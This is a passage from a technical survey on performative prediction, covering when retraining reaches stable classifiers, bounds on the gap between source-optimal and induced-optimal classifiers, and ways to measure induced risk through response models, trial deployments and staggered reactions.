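In this example, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the distribution by only about 0.003 in earth mover's distance, because most of the cluster travels just 0.01. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that a sensitive map, meaning one where this distance is bounded in proportion to the change in the classifier, doesn't guarantee that a stable classifier exists under the 0-1 loss.

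Jagadeesan and colleagues also doubt that real people respond so precisely. Many lenders used a credit score cutoff of 620, but a 2003 dataset shows no jump in the distribution there. In a field experiment in Kenya, participants who saw the exact decision rule tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Scores on New York's school exit exams did bunch at the cutoffs, but this was because teachers adjusted the grades. If each person misjudges the threshold by a small random amount, the cluster at the threshold spreads out and the gap below it fills in. They prove that a locally stable classifier then exists, meaning roughly that no small change to it reduces the error on its own distribution. Under weak conditions, this remains true when some people never respond.

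A smooth, strongly convex loss doesn't guarantee a stable point either if the population's response jumps. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with squared loss where the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1. Such jumps occur when people act on a cutoff, as when doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk exceeds it.

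### Strong responses and mixtures of models

A stable point exists if the set of parameters is bounded and closed, the loss is convex and continuous, and the map is sensitive for some finite ε, but it can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. The result holds even for squared loss and a linear response.

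Using older data can slightly widen the conditions under which retraining converges. Khorsandi and colleagues train on an equal mix of data from the last two deployments, which leaves the set of stable points unchanged. They measure the response by χ² divergence instead of the earth mover's distance, and in that setting the ratio corresponding to εβ/γ can be as high as 1.155 instead of 1.

For linear responses, a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge however strong the feedback is. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the videos with high forecasts. Suppose a video's quality alone earns it s minutes, and each predicted minute adds e more. Retraining on squared loss then turns a forecast f into s + ef. With e = 1.5, a forecast that starts at 0 becomes s, then 2.5s,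 then 4.75s, and keeps growing. If the platform adds a penalty of δf² to the loss, the next forecast is

(s + ef)/(1 + δ),

which converges whenever e is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ = 1 it settles at 2s, so the platform ranks videos by quality. People actually watch for 4s minutes, however, so the forecasts are too low by half, and they are not stable for the original loss. The only forecast that is stable for the original loss is −2s, which ranks the videos in reverse. Here the penalty removes a stable point that nobody would want, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* cautions that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may also remove meaningful ones.

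Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. The coin's first values of q were 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248. The second change is a fifth of the first, so e = 0.2, and m = 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2. Without further retraining, the developer can then calculate both the stable point, m/(1 − e) = 0.25, and the induced-optimal value, m/(1 − 2e) = 1/3, which retraining would never reach. These calculations work only if the response is linear and stays the same from one round to the next.

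Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, let the institution choose at random among several models instead of looking for a single stable one. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that a stable mixture can be found for any distribution map, even a discontinuous one.

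The proof uses no-regret algorithms, which choose a model in each round and end up with an average loss almost as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This guarantee holds even if an opponent picks the data after seeing each model, so it also holds when a population reacts to each model. As a result, an equal mixture of all the models the algorithm deployed is approximately stable.

One such algorithm, for strongly convex losses, retrains on all past data instead of only the latest. In the example where retraining alternated between 0 and 1, if the first forecast is 1, the next ones are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7. They approach 1/2, which is also the forecast with the lowest induced loss.

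This method can require many deployments, which often cost an institution more than collecting data does. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number to roughly d·log(1/δ) for a model with d parameters and a tolerance of δ. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when δ is small. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model. The original convergence theorem does not cover a ratio of exactly 1.

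These guarantees apply to convex losses, not to the error rate, and a stable mixture may not have a low induced risk. For example, a lender that always uses rule A has a stable mixture with one member, but it misclassifies 26% of its applicants when it could misclassify 16%.

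## How large the difference can be: bounds and simulations

The gap between the source-optimal and induced-optimal classifiers was as large as 0.2 in the earlier examples, but those used invented populations with a fully specified response. Chen and colleagues prove general bounds on how much a classifier's error can rise after deployment and how far the source-optimal classifier can be from the induced-optimal one. Source data alone can't supply such bounds, because an arbitrary distribution map can give a classifier any induced risk. Each bound therefore includes a measure of how far deployment moves the population, and a developer who has only source data must estimate that measure or assume a value for it.

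### From source risk to induced risk

The first result, Theorem 3.1 in the 2023 paper, is the classical bound from domain adaptation with D(h) as the target:

R(h; D(h)) ≤ R(h; D_S) + λ + d.

The term d measures how far the features moved, to the extent that classifiers in H can detect it. It is the largest change, from D_S to D(h), in the share of people on whom two classifiers in H disagree. (The paper defines a distance twice as large and then halves it.) The term λ is the lowest sum of errors on D_S and D(h) that a single classifier in H can achieve. It is large when no classifier in H fits both populations, for instance because people's labels changed.

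The proof is short. Let g be the classifier with the lowest total error.

1. If h is wrong about a person, then either g is wrong too or h and g disagree. On D(h), the error of h is therefore at most the error of g plus the share of people on whom they disagree.
2. That share is at most d higher on D(h) than on D_S.
3. On D_S, h and g can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the share there is at most R(h; D_S) + R(g; D_S).

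Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of g sum to λ.

In the school example with pure gaming, a threshold of 0.5 has a source risk of 0. A threshold just above 0.5 makes almost no errors on either population, so λ is effectively 0. Before the announcement, 20% of applicants were in the range from 0.3 to 0.5, and afterwards none are, so d is 0.2. The bound is therefore 0.2, which equals the induced risk. For a threshold of 0.7, the source risk is 0.2 and d is again 0.2, so the bound is 0.4. The induced risk is actually 0, because the response removes errors in this case, but the formula adds d regardless.

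λ is the harder term to estimate because it depends on labels from D(h). In the early-warning example, the students' features never change, so d is 0. Predicting "drop out" has a source risk of 0.4 and an induced risk of 0.8 once the school helps. The best single prediction for both populations is "graduate", which is wrong 60% of the time without help and 20% of the time with it. So λ is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the bound is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

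The same difficulty affects ordinary distribution shift. According to *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), existing bounds that allow the probability of Y given X to change contain a term for that change that can't be estimated from data. The paper proposes a bound that can be estimated, for shifts in general rather than those a classifier causes. Estimating that bound would still require data from the new population, which don't exist until the classifier is deployed.

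### Distance from the lowest induced risk

Theorem 3.2 compares a classifier h with the induced-optimal one:

R(h; D(h)) − R(h_T*; D(h_T*)) ≤ ½[λ′ + R(h; D(h)) + R(h; D(h_T*))] + d′.

Here λ′ and d′ are the same two quantities as before, now comparing D(h) with D(h_T*). The induced risk of h appears on both sides, so a developer would have to know it already in order to calculate the bound on it. Solving for it gives

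R(h; D(h)) ≤ 2R(h_T*; D(h_T*)) + R(h; D(h_T*)) + λ′ + 2d′.

Theorem 3.1 gives a better result with less work. If we put D(h_T*) in the place of D_S, it becomes

R(h; D(h)) ≤ R(h; D(h_T*)) + λ′ + d′,

which is never higher, because it leaves out the first term and one of the two d′s.

For the school's thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, λ′ is 0 and d′ is 0.4, since 40% of applicants score from 0.5 up to 0.7 after the school announces 0.5 and nobody does after it announces 0.7. Theorem 3.2 bounds the gap by 0.5 and the direct route bounds it by 0.4, while the true gap is 0.2.

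In the doctoral thesis *Learning and Socially Responsible Decision-Making with Strategic Feedback*, which reprints most of these results, Chen (2024) argues that Theorem 3.2 is mainly useful because it lets a decision-maker estimate the lowest achievable induced risk from the known induced risk of one classifier. But a school that had deployed a threshold of 0.5 and measured an error rate of 0.2 would learn only that the lowest induced risk is at least −0.3, which is true of any error rate.

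Chen acknowledges that it is generally unclear how to compute these bounds, since they depend on D(h) and h_T*. He suggests assuming one or more models of the response and taking the worst result. This can help when a model describes how features change but leaves the labels uncertain. If the model also determines the labels, the developer can calculate the induced risk directly and doesn't need a bound.

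### A floor on the larger of the two errors

Theorem 3.3 works in the other direction. It gives a value that the source risk and the induced risk of h can't both be below:

max{R(h; D_S), R(h; D(h))} ≥ ½(|change in the positive share| − |change in the accepted share|).

The positive share is the fraction of people with positive labels, and the accepted share is the fraction that h accepts. In any population, the two differ by at most h's error rate, because only a mistake can put someone in one group and not the other. If the positive share changes by 30 percentage points and the accepted share by 10, the other 20 points must come from errors before deployment, after it, or both, so the two error rates add up to at least 20% and the larger is at least 10%.

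In the early-warning example, help raises the share of these students who graduate from 40% to 80%, while the classifier still predicts "drop out" for all of them. The floor is 0.2, and the actual errors are 0.4 without help and 0.8 with it. In the school's gaming example, nobody's label changes but the accepted share rises from 50% to 70%. The floor is therefore −0.1, which every classifier satisfies because error can't be negative.

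When people respond by trying to get accepted, we should expect the lower bound to be zero or negative. If the only response is that some rejected people move across the threshold, the accepted share rises by the fraction who moved. The positive share can't change by more than that, since nobody else's label changes.

For covariate shift, Chen and colleagues list three assumptions under which the floor is positive (Theorem 4.6). The first two imply that neither the positive share nor the accepted share falls. The third is written as a condition on a covariance, but it is equivalent to the positive share rising by more than the accepted share. The floor is positive exactly when this happens, so the theorem assumes its conclusion.

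Corollary 3.4 replaces the change in the accepted share with the total variation distance between the old and new feature distributions, which is the largest change in the share of people within any set of feature values. The resulting floor depends on the positive share and the feature distribution after deployment, although Chen writes that it contains no quantity that depends on the induced distribution and that a decision-maker can therefore compute it before deployment. Under covariate shift, this floor can never be positive, because the share of positives at each feature value stays the same, so the overall positive share can't change by more than the total variation distance.

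### Covariate shift and the variance of importance weights

Theorem 4.2 bounds the gap that matters most to a developer who trained on source data:

gap = R(h_S*; D(h_S*)) − R(h_T*; D(h_T*)).

It uses the importance weights ω from the lending example, the ratios of new to old shares. Under covariate shift, the induced risk is the weighted average of the source errors, and because the weights average 1, it equals the source risk plus a covariance:

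R(h; D(h)) = R(h; D_S) + Cov(ω, error of h).

The covariance is the classifier's steering effect. Write this equation for both classifiers and subtract. The source risk of h_S* is no higher than that of h_T*, so dropping both source risks can only increase the right side:

gap ≤ Cov(ω_S, error of h_S*) − Cov(ω_T, error of h_T*),

where ω_S and ω_T are the weights that the two classifiers induce. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. The error is 1 with some probability e and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is √(e(1 − e)), which is at most √e. Using the source risk of h_T* for both classifiers gives the theorem:

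gap ≤ √R(h_T*; D_S) × [sd(ω_S) + sd(ω_T)].

The bound is small if h_T* makes few errors on the source data, or if neither classifier moves people much.

In the three-band lending example, rule A is source-optimal and rule B is induced-optimal. Their weights have standard deviations of 0.447 and 0.548, and the source risk of B is 0.27, so the bound is about 0.52, while the true gap is 0.10. Most of the slack comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which allows for people moving exactly in proportion to where the errors are. The actual covariances are 0.07 for A and −0.11 for B, so the bound before that step is 0.18.

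The proof doesn't require covariate shift. Every step still works if we define each weight as a ratio for a combination of X and Y instead of X alone. The theorem therefore also covers gaming and changed outcomes, as long as the weights exist.

### The gap in the paper's own response model

Chen and colleagues apply Theorem 4.2 to their model of applicants whose attempts can fail. Scores are uniform, and only rejected people within a distance B of the threshold τ try to raise theirs. B is their reach (and has nothing to do with rule B). As before, the chance of success falls steadily from 1 at the threshold to 0 at the limit of their reach. Someone who starts at x and succeeds lands anywhere between τ and x + B with equal probability. (The paper prints a different upper end, τ + |B − x|, which can exceed the person's reach, but its weights are correct for x + B.)

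The weight is therefore near 0 just below the threshold, where almost everyone moves up. It jumps to 2 just above the threshold and falls back to 1 at τ + B. It is also 1 at points more than B below the threshold. The variance of the weights is 2B/3 for any threshold τ between B and 1 − B.

To calculate the risks, we also need labels. Suppose that a person with score x is able to do the work with probability x, and that this remains true after they move, so the shift is a covariate shift. The source risk is then

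R(h_τ; D_S) = τ² − τ + ½,

which is lowest at a threshold of 0.5, where it is 0.25.

After the announcement, a share B/2 of all applicants move. On average they start at τ − B/3 and land at τ + B/3. Before moving, they were rejected, which was a mistake with probability τ − B/3. After moving, they are accepted, which is a mistake with probability 1 − τ − B/3. The difference between these probabilities is 1 − 2τ, so

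R(h_τ; D(h_τ)) = τ² − τ + ½ + (B/2)(1 − 2τ) = τ² − (1 + B)τ + (1 + B)/2.

When B is at most 1/3, the induced risk is lowest at τ = (1 + B)/2, where it equals (1 − B²)/4. At the source-optimal threshold it is still ¼, so the gap is B²/4.

With a reach of 0.2, the induced-optimal threshold is 0.6 and the gap is 0.01. The source risk at 0.6 is 0.26, so Theorem 4.2 gives

√0.26 × 2 × √(0.4/3) ≈ 0.37,

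about 37 times the true gap. The comparison gets worse as the response gets weaker, because the gap shrinks with the square of B and the bound only with its square root. With a reach of 0.02, the gap is 0.0001 and the bound is about 0.115. The main reason is that the labels are noisy. About a quarter of decisions are wrong under either threshold, and the bound treats all of these errors as if the response could line up with them.

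Proposition 4.7 states the result for this model as

gap ≤ √((2B/3) × R(h_T*; D_S)),

which is half of what Theorem 4.2 yields. Each classifier's weights have a standard deviation of √(2B/3), and the theorem adds the two, but the proposition includes only one. With a reach of 0.2 it gives 0.19. That is still well above the true gap in this example, but the theorem doesn't justify it, and the thesis repeats it unchanged. Chen adds that a decision-maker can evaluate this bound without knowing how D(h) depends on h, using the source data and an estimate of h_T*. Getting that estimate would normally require knowing how people respond.

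With a reach of 0.2, the accepted share rises by 0.1 and the positive share by only about 0.013, so the floor from Theorem 3.3 is −0.043. At a threshold of 0.5, the actual error is 0.25 both before and after the response.

The model also depends on people overshooting the threshold by varying amounts. Someone who moved no further than necessary to be accepted would stop exactly at τ. If everyone did so, a tenth of the population would sit at a single score that had probability zero before. The importance weight there would be infinite, its variance would not exist, and Theorem 4.2 would give no bound. The induced risk would rise by B²/6 at every threshold, because those who moved would land at τ instead of τ + B/3 on average, but the best threshold and the gap would not change.

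### Label shift

Under label shift, deployment changes only the positive share, from p to p(h). Theorem 5.1 bounds the gap between the source-optimal and induced-optimal classifiers by

|p(h_S*) − p(h_T*)| + (1 + p) × (|difference in TPR| + |difference in FPR|).

The first term is small if the two classifiers have similar effects on people, and the second is small if the classifiers make similar decisions on the source data.

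One step of the printed proof is wrong in general. It fails, for example, if p is 0.2 and both classifiers raise the positive share to 0.9. The theorem is still true, and a different argument gives a tighter bound. Write p_S and p_T for the two induced positive shares, and δ_S and δ_T for each classifier's error rate on positives minus its error rate on negatives. Under label shift, deployment changes the risk of h_S* by (p_S − p)δ_S and that of h_T* by (p_T − p)δ_T. Since h_S* has the lower source risk,

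gap ≤ (p_S − p)δ_S − (p_T − p)δ_T = (p_S − p_T)δ_S + (p_T − p)(δ_S − δ_T).

The size of δ_S is at most 1, and δ_S and δ_T differ by at most the sum of the differences in TPR and FPR. These two bounds give the theorem with |p_T − p| in place of 1 + p.

For rules V and W from the earlier label-shift example, the true gap is 0.013. Theorem 5.1 bounds it by 0.20, and the tighter version of that theorem bounds it by 0.046. Even Theorem 4.2, with weights that depend on the label, gives a smaller bound here than Theorem 5.1, at 0.14.

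Theorem 5.2 is the floor from Theorem 3.3 in the case of label shift. When the positive share changes by some amount, the accepted share changes by that amount times |TPR − FPR|. The floor becomes

½ × |p(h) − p| × (1 − |TPR − FPR|).

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the positive share stays the same or the classifier is always right or always wrong. For rule V it is 0.0125, compared with a source risk of 0.2.

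Proposition 5.3 tries to remove the remaining unknown, p(h), by assuming replicator dynamics, the model in which people copy whichever label the classifier gets right more often. As printed, it states that

|p(h_S*) − p(h_T*)| ≤ p × |difference in source risk| × |difference in TPR| / (product of the source risks).

The printed bound on the difference between two rules' induced positive shares does not always hold. Suppose half the population is positive and both rules have a true positive rate of 0.99, with false positive rates of 0.8 and 0.9. Their source risks are 0.405 and 0.455, and the model gives induced positive shares of 0.832 and 0.908. The shares differ by 0.076, but the bound is 0 because the true positive rates are equal.

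The mistake in the proof is to bound a difference between two products by the product of the differences. The proof also divides by the two accuracies where the proposition divides by the two error rates, but the example contradicts both versions. A correct bound adds the differences instead of multiplying them:

|p(h_S*) − p(h_T*)| ≤ p × (|difference in source risk| + |difference in TPR|) / (product of the source accuracies).

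For the two rules, this gives 0.077, just above the true difference. Under replicator dynamics, a developer has little use for these bounds because the model determines p(h) exactly from the source risk and the true positive rate. The developer can therefore calculate each classifier's induced risk from source data.

### Simulations

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested the covariate-shift bound on two synthetic datasets and two public medical ones, Heart and Diabetes. They trained one classifier on the source data and another on the same data with importance weights, then compared their induced risks. The last column shows the lower bound from Theorem 3.3.

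| Dataset | Gap in induced risk | Upper bound on the gap | Bound divided by gap | Source risk of h_S* | Floor on the larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented 1 | 0.0643 | 0.0755 | 1.2 | 0.0717 | 0.0058 |
| Invented 2 | 0.0134 | 0.3560 | 27 | 0.1070 | −0.0431 |
| Heart | 0.0016 | 0.2247 | 140 | 0.0885 | 0.0040 |
| Diabetes | 0.0122 | 0.4100 | 34 | 0.2122 | 0.0258 |

The upper bound is close to the gap only in the first dataset. A developer who saw a bound of 0.22 for Heart might spend a lot of effort on modelling the response, which could gain at most 0.0016.

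The calculated lower bounds add nothing to what source data already show. No classifier in the class has a lower source risk than h_S*, so if training came close to the optimum, the source risk of h_S* is also a lower bound on the larger error. This risk is at least eight times the calculated bound wherever that bound is positive.

Liu and colleagues chose the responses by writing formulas for the weights. In the synthetic datasets, the weight rises with the square root of the distance above the threshold and falls with the square root of the distance below it. The population therefore grows most at scores far above the threshold, whereas people who respond to get accepted would gather just above it. As printed, the formula also gives negative weights to scores more than about 1.56 below the threshold.

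For Heart and Diabetes, the weight formula includes the classifier's squared error on each case with a negative coefficient, so cases the classifier gets wrong lose weight. This removes some of the error by assumption. Because the weight depends on the true label, the shift is also not purely covariate shift. The upper bound still holds, since its proof allows such weights, but the small gaps are weak evidence of how patients or doctors would respond to a real classifier.

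In one set of further simulations in the 2023 paper, a computer generates three related features and a label, and the developer trains a logistic regression and varies its cutoff to find the best one before and after the response. For covariate shift, each rejected person's first feature drops by a fixed amount, and accepted people's features don't change. Rejection makes people's features worse here, whereas in the response model above it prompts people to improve. For label shift, each person's new label is random, with probabilities that depend on the old label and the decision. The gaps were positive and within the bounds in all four datasets. Chen describes the upper bounds as "relatively loose" for covariate shift and of the same order of magnitude as the gaps for label shift.

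The simulations could show how large the gap is for a plausible response, though this depends on how realistic the simulated response is. A positive gap alone is weak evidence, because the induced-optimal classifier has the lowest induced risk by definition, so the gap can't be negative. Agreement with a theorem is also weak evidence, because a correct simulation that meets the theorem's assumptions can't violate it.

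The most realistic starting point is a set of more than 300,000 TransUnion credit scores, known as the FICO data. Chen and colleagues used the score distributions of four demographic groups to generate a population with equal numbers from each. Each person's score, scaled to between 0 and 1, is their probability of having a positive label. In each round, the lender deploys the source-optimal classifier for the current population, and every score then changes by up to 1% depending on the decision and up to 0.5% depending on the label. The resulting population is the source for the next round. Over the rounds shown, the gap stayed positive and below the upper bound, and the floor was positive. Only the initial score distributions come from real data, and Chen and colleagues chose both percentages.

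Another simulation measures how much accuracy a developer could gain by knowing the response. It uses replicator dynamics with one normally distributed feature and a table that assigns a utility to each combination of label and decision. Because the response follows a known formula, Chen and colleagues could write the induced risk as a function of the threshold and minimise it step by step. For every utility table and initial positive share they tried, the threshold they found was more accurate after the response than the source-optimal threshold. They used the same formula for training and testing, so these gains assume perfect knowledge of the response.

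### Later bounds

How much better a later bound can be depends mainly on its assumptions about the response. Kirev and colleagues assume that the developer knows the type of response. They use only the original data to construct an unbiased estimate of the induced risk, which is one that is correct on average over random samples. The developer can then minimise this estimate, and the remaining error comes from the limited sample size rather than from a worst-case response.

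Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, assume much less. Their bounds require only standard conditions on the loss and a response that is sensitive in the earlier sense, meaning that a small change in the model moves the population a small distance. They acknowledge that this generality loosens the bounds. They also treat a case the earlier theorems leave out, where the people in the training sample react to the model too. For example, a company might test a navigation app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it in the whole Bay Area.

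In the worst case, the drivers in the test make the predictions come true, and the other drivers do the opposite. The model then looks accurate in the sample but fails in the population. The bounds therefore grow with the share of people in the sample who responded. Collecting more data doesn't remove this part of the bound unless that share shrinks toward zero.

Rodemann and colleagues apply the bounds to German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3%, had at least one changed feature 14 days later. If a model is retrained on the changed data, its average logarithmic loss on the original population is at most 0.3 higher than on its training data, with 95% confidence. The changed features account for 0.29 of this bound and random sampling for 0.01. A model that always forecasts 50% has a logarithmic loss of 0.69, so even changes in 3% of people produce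 a bound almost half that size. Rodemann and colleagues present this as an illustration, because a real application would require records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable.

In another simulation, an employment agency gives job training to the people with the highest predicted risk of staying unemployed, and the training is assumed to always work. The bound grew as the share of people in training rose from 1% to 50%, which means that an agency that trains more people has a weaker guarantee of how its model will perform on others.

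Even if these bounds were tight, they would not measure the gap between h_S* and h_T*. Rodemann and colleagues define a model's excess risk after deployment as its induced risk minus the lowest risk that any allowed model would have on the same induced distribution. A stable classifier therefore has zero excess risk. The lender's rule A is stable, but its 26% error rate is 10 percentage points above the lowest induced risk.

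## Measuring induced risk

A lender can measure the induced risk of a rule it has deployed by counting the rule's mistakes. But the count depends on how long applicants have had to react, and the lender doesn't normally find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. To estimate the induced risk of a rule that nobody has deployed, the lender needs either a model of how applicants would react or an experiment.

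### When to measure

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic definition assumes the population reacts to every classifier as if it were the first deployed. Real applicants may take months to hear about a new rule, and until then they act on the old one.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition rule. If d is the present distribution and the institution deploys h, the next distribution is

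d′ = Tr(d; h).

The same classifier can now face different distributions, depending on what came before it. In one of their examples, a share δ of each period's population has reacted fully to the current classifier, and the rest looks like the population of the period before:

d_t = (1 − δ)d_{t−1} + δD(h).

If the institution keeps h in place, d_t gradually approaches D(h). Suppose δ is 0.2 per month, and the lender from the three-band example starts from the source distribution. Rules A and B then have these error rates:

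| Time since deployment | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reaction | 0.190 | 0.270 |
| Month 1 | 0.204 | 0.248 |
| Month 2 | 0.215 | 0.230 |
| Month 3 | 0.224 | 0.216 |
| Month 6 | 0.242 | 0.189 |
| Long run | 0.260 | 0.160 |

Rule A makes fewer errors per month for the first two months, and rule B makes fewer from the third month on. B's cumulative errors are lower than A's only from the fifth month, so a lender that expects to replace its rule after four months should choose A.

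The measured error also depends on the rule used before. If the lender has used B for years and switches to A, its error rate falls from 0.160 to 0.148 in the first month, because most applicants are still reacting to B. In the second month it rises to 0.170. A one-month trial would therefore favor the wrong rule, unless the lender planned to use A for only a month.

Brown and colleagues define a classifier's long-run loss as its loss on the distribution that no longer changes when the institution keeps deploying that classifier. Exactly one such distribution exists if, under any fixed classifier, the transition rule shrinks the distance between any two populations by at least some constant factor. Without that condition, the population may never settle. For example, drivers who meet a traffic jam one day may all take the other road the next day, and then switch back. A navigation app's induced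 risk would then have to be averaged over several days. Farina and Perdomo let the distribution depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models, as it might on a music platform, but they guarantee a form of stability rather than a low long-run risk.

If the response follows the geometric pattern, the lender can estimate the long-run error rate from the first two months. Rule B's error rate falls by 0.022 in the first month and by 0.0176 in the second. Each drop is 0.8 times the one before, so the drops add up to 0.022/(1 − 0.8) = 0.11, which gives a long-run error rate of 0.16. This extrapolation is fragile in practice because, with 1,000 applicants a month, the sampling error in a monthly change is about 0.02, about as large as the change itself. Brown and colleagues also concede that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition rule exists.

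### Late and missing labels

If the label is full repayment of a three-year loan, the lender has to wait three years to observe it and may have used several rules by then. The lender therefore needs to record which rule was in use when each person applied, and how long it had been in use. Missed payments in the first few months can be observed sooner, but they are a different label.

For rejected applicants, the label never arrives. The next table shows 1,000 applicants under each rule after they have fully reacted to it.

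| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 400 |
| Accepted, and default | 250 | 20 |
| Rejected | 200 | 600 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 10 | 140 |
| Induced risk | 26% | 16% |
| Error rate among accepted applicants | 31% | 5% |

A lender that counts only the loans it made overestimates the induced risk of A and underestimates that of B. It still ranks them correctly here, but it would think B is better by 26 percentage points when the real difference is 10. The bias favors strict rules in general, because the lender doesn't count turning away a good borrower as an error.

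One remedy is to accept some rejected applicants at random. Under rule B, the lender could accept 60 of the 600, of whom about 14 would repay. Multiplying by ten puts the missing errors at about 140. The resulting estimate of the induced risk has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the lender takes losses on about 46 defaults. If applicants find out about the lottery, it also becomes part of the rule they react to.

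### Modeling the response

The easiest way to estimate the risk of an undeployed rule is to assume how individuals respond and apply that assumption to source data. In the school example, if applicants can add r to their scores without becoming more able, a threshold t has an induced risk of |t − r − 0.5|. A school that assumes r = 0.2 expects no errors at a threshold of 0.7. If r is actually 0.15, the school will wrongly reject 5% of applicants, and if nobody prepares, it will wrongly reject 20%. Reweighting the source data has a similar weakness, because someone must supply the new share of each feature value and covariate shift must hold.

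Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, estimate the response from data instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Deploy a range of randomly chosen models and record the data that each one produces.
2. Choose a family of possible distribution maps and fit its parameters to these data.
3. Find the model with the lowest induced risk under the fitted map, which takes only computation.

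The fitting step is simple if people move to the cutoff whenever it is within reach. If the school announces a threshold of 0.5 and a fifth of all applicants score exactly 0.5, their reach must be 0.2, because the original scores were uniform. With 1,000 applicants, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.013. But the size of the cluster at 0.5 doesn't show whether preparing made anyone more able, so the school still needs labels.

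The family of maps in the second step may not contain the true map. Lin and Zrnic illustrate this with a coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the published forecast. The developer wrongly assumes the probability is linear in θ, 0.5 + βθ, and deploys forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, the fitted β approaches μ + 0.75η.

How much this mistake matters depends on the curve. If μ and η are both 0.1, the method chooses a forecast of 0.635, and the best forecast is 0.634. If μ is 0.05 and η is 0.3, it chooses 0.806, with a squared loss of 0.200, while the best forecast is 1, with a loss of 0.150. More data would not help the developer find that better forecast.

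Lin and Zrnic prove that the chosen model's induced risk exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest difference, over all models, between the true induced risk and the induced risk the fitted map would give with unlimited data. For the second coin it is 0.075, so the bound is twice that, 0.15, while the actual excess is 0.05. If risk is an error rate and the fitted map correctly describes 95% of people, the misspecification error is at most 0.05, whatever the other 5% do. The excess is then at most 10 percentage points, plus the part due to sampling.

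In simulations, the plug-in method quickly came close to the lowest induced risk when the assumed response was right, and settled at a somewhat higher risk when it was wrong. A search that assumed no particular response improved slowly. The theory assumes that each observation comes from its own randomly chosen model, which a website can arrange far more easily than a bank can.

### Trial deployments

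An institution that doesn't trust any model of the response can deploy several classifiers and keep the one that does best. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines. The institution learns how well a classifier does only by deploying it, just as a gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, so it will have to deploy some bad classifiers while looking for a good one.

Deploying a classifier reveals more than playing a slot machine does. Labeled data from D(g) give the risk of every other classifier h on that distribution, and R(h; D(h)) can't be far from R(h; D(g)) if h and g are similar and the response is gradual. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) that makes use of this. It relies on the bound

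|R(h; D(h)) − R(h; D(g))| ≤ Lε × (distance between h and g),

where, as in the results on retraining, L limits how fast the loss changes with the data and ε how fast the data change with the model.

For the coin that follows its forecast, with m = e = 0.2, L is 1 and ε is 0.2. Suppose the developer deploys q = 0.25 and finds a squared loss of 0.1875, while q = 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on the same data. The two values of q are 0.25 apart, so the induced loss of q = 0.5 must be between 0.20 and 0.30. Even 0.20 is worse than 0.1875, so the developer can rule out q = 0.5 without deploying it. The same calculation rules out every q below 0.05 or above 0.45.

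The bound doesn't work for an error rate when people can move across a cutoff, because the 0-1 loss jumps there. When all the school's applicants respond, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the distribution by only about 0.004, but that shift raises the new threshold's error rate from 1% to 19%.

Trials also require more data as models get larger. According to Lin and Zrnic, the excess risk of the bandit method shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)) for a model with d parameters, compared with roughly n^(−1/2) for the statistical part of the plug-in method's excess risk. With ten parameters, halving the statistical part takes about four times as much data for the plug-in method, while halving the excess risk of the bandit method takes 2,048 times as much. The bandit method has no misspecification error, so it should have lower excess risk given enough data, but collecting that much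 may take longer than any institution can wait.

The number of deployments often matters more than the number of observations, since each deployment affects real people and its effects may take months to settle. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that a developer needs far fewer deployments if they collect more data between them. However, this guarantee applies to reaching the stable model, not the induced-optimal one.

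### Estimating the effect of predictions

If predictions change outcomes but not features, an analyst may be able to learn this effect from existing records. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) learn the outcome from both the features and the old model's prediction. The analyst can then substitute a new model's predictions and calculate its induced risk.

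This can fail if the old predictions were always the same function of the features. Suppose the developer of the coin model has only used q = 0.25, and in the records Y = 1 in 75% of cases where X = +1. This fits both a coin with m = 0.2 and e = 0.2 and a coin with m = 0.25 that is unaffected by forecasts. The induced-optimal q is 1/3 for the first coin and 0.25 for the second, and no amount of data collected at q = 0.25 can distinguish them.

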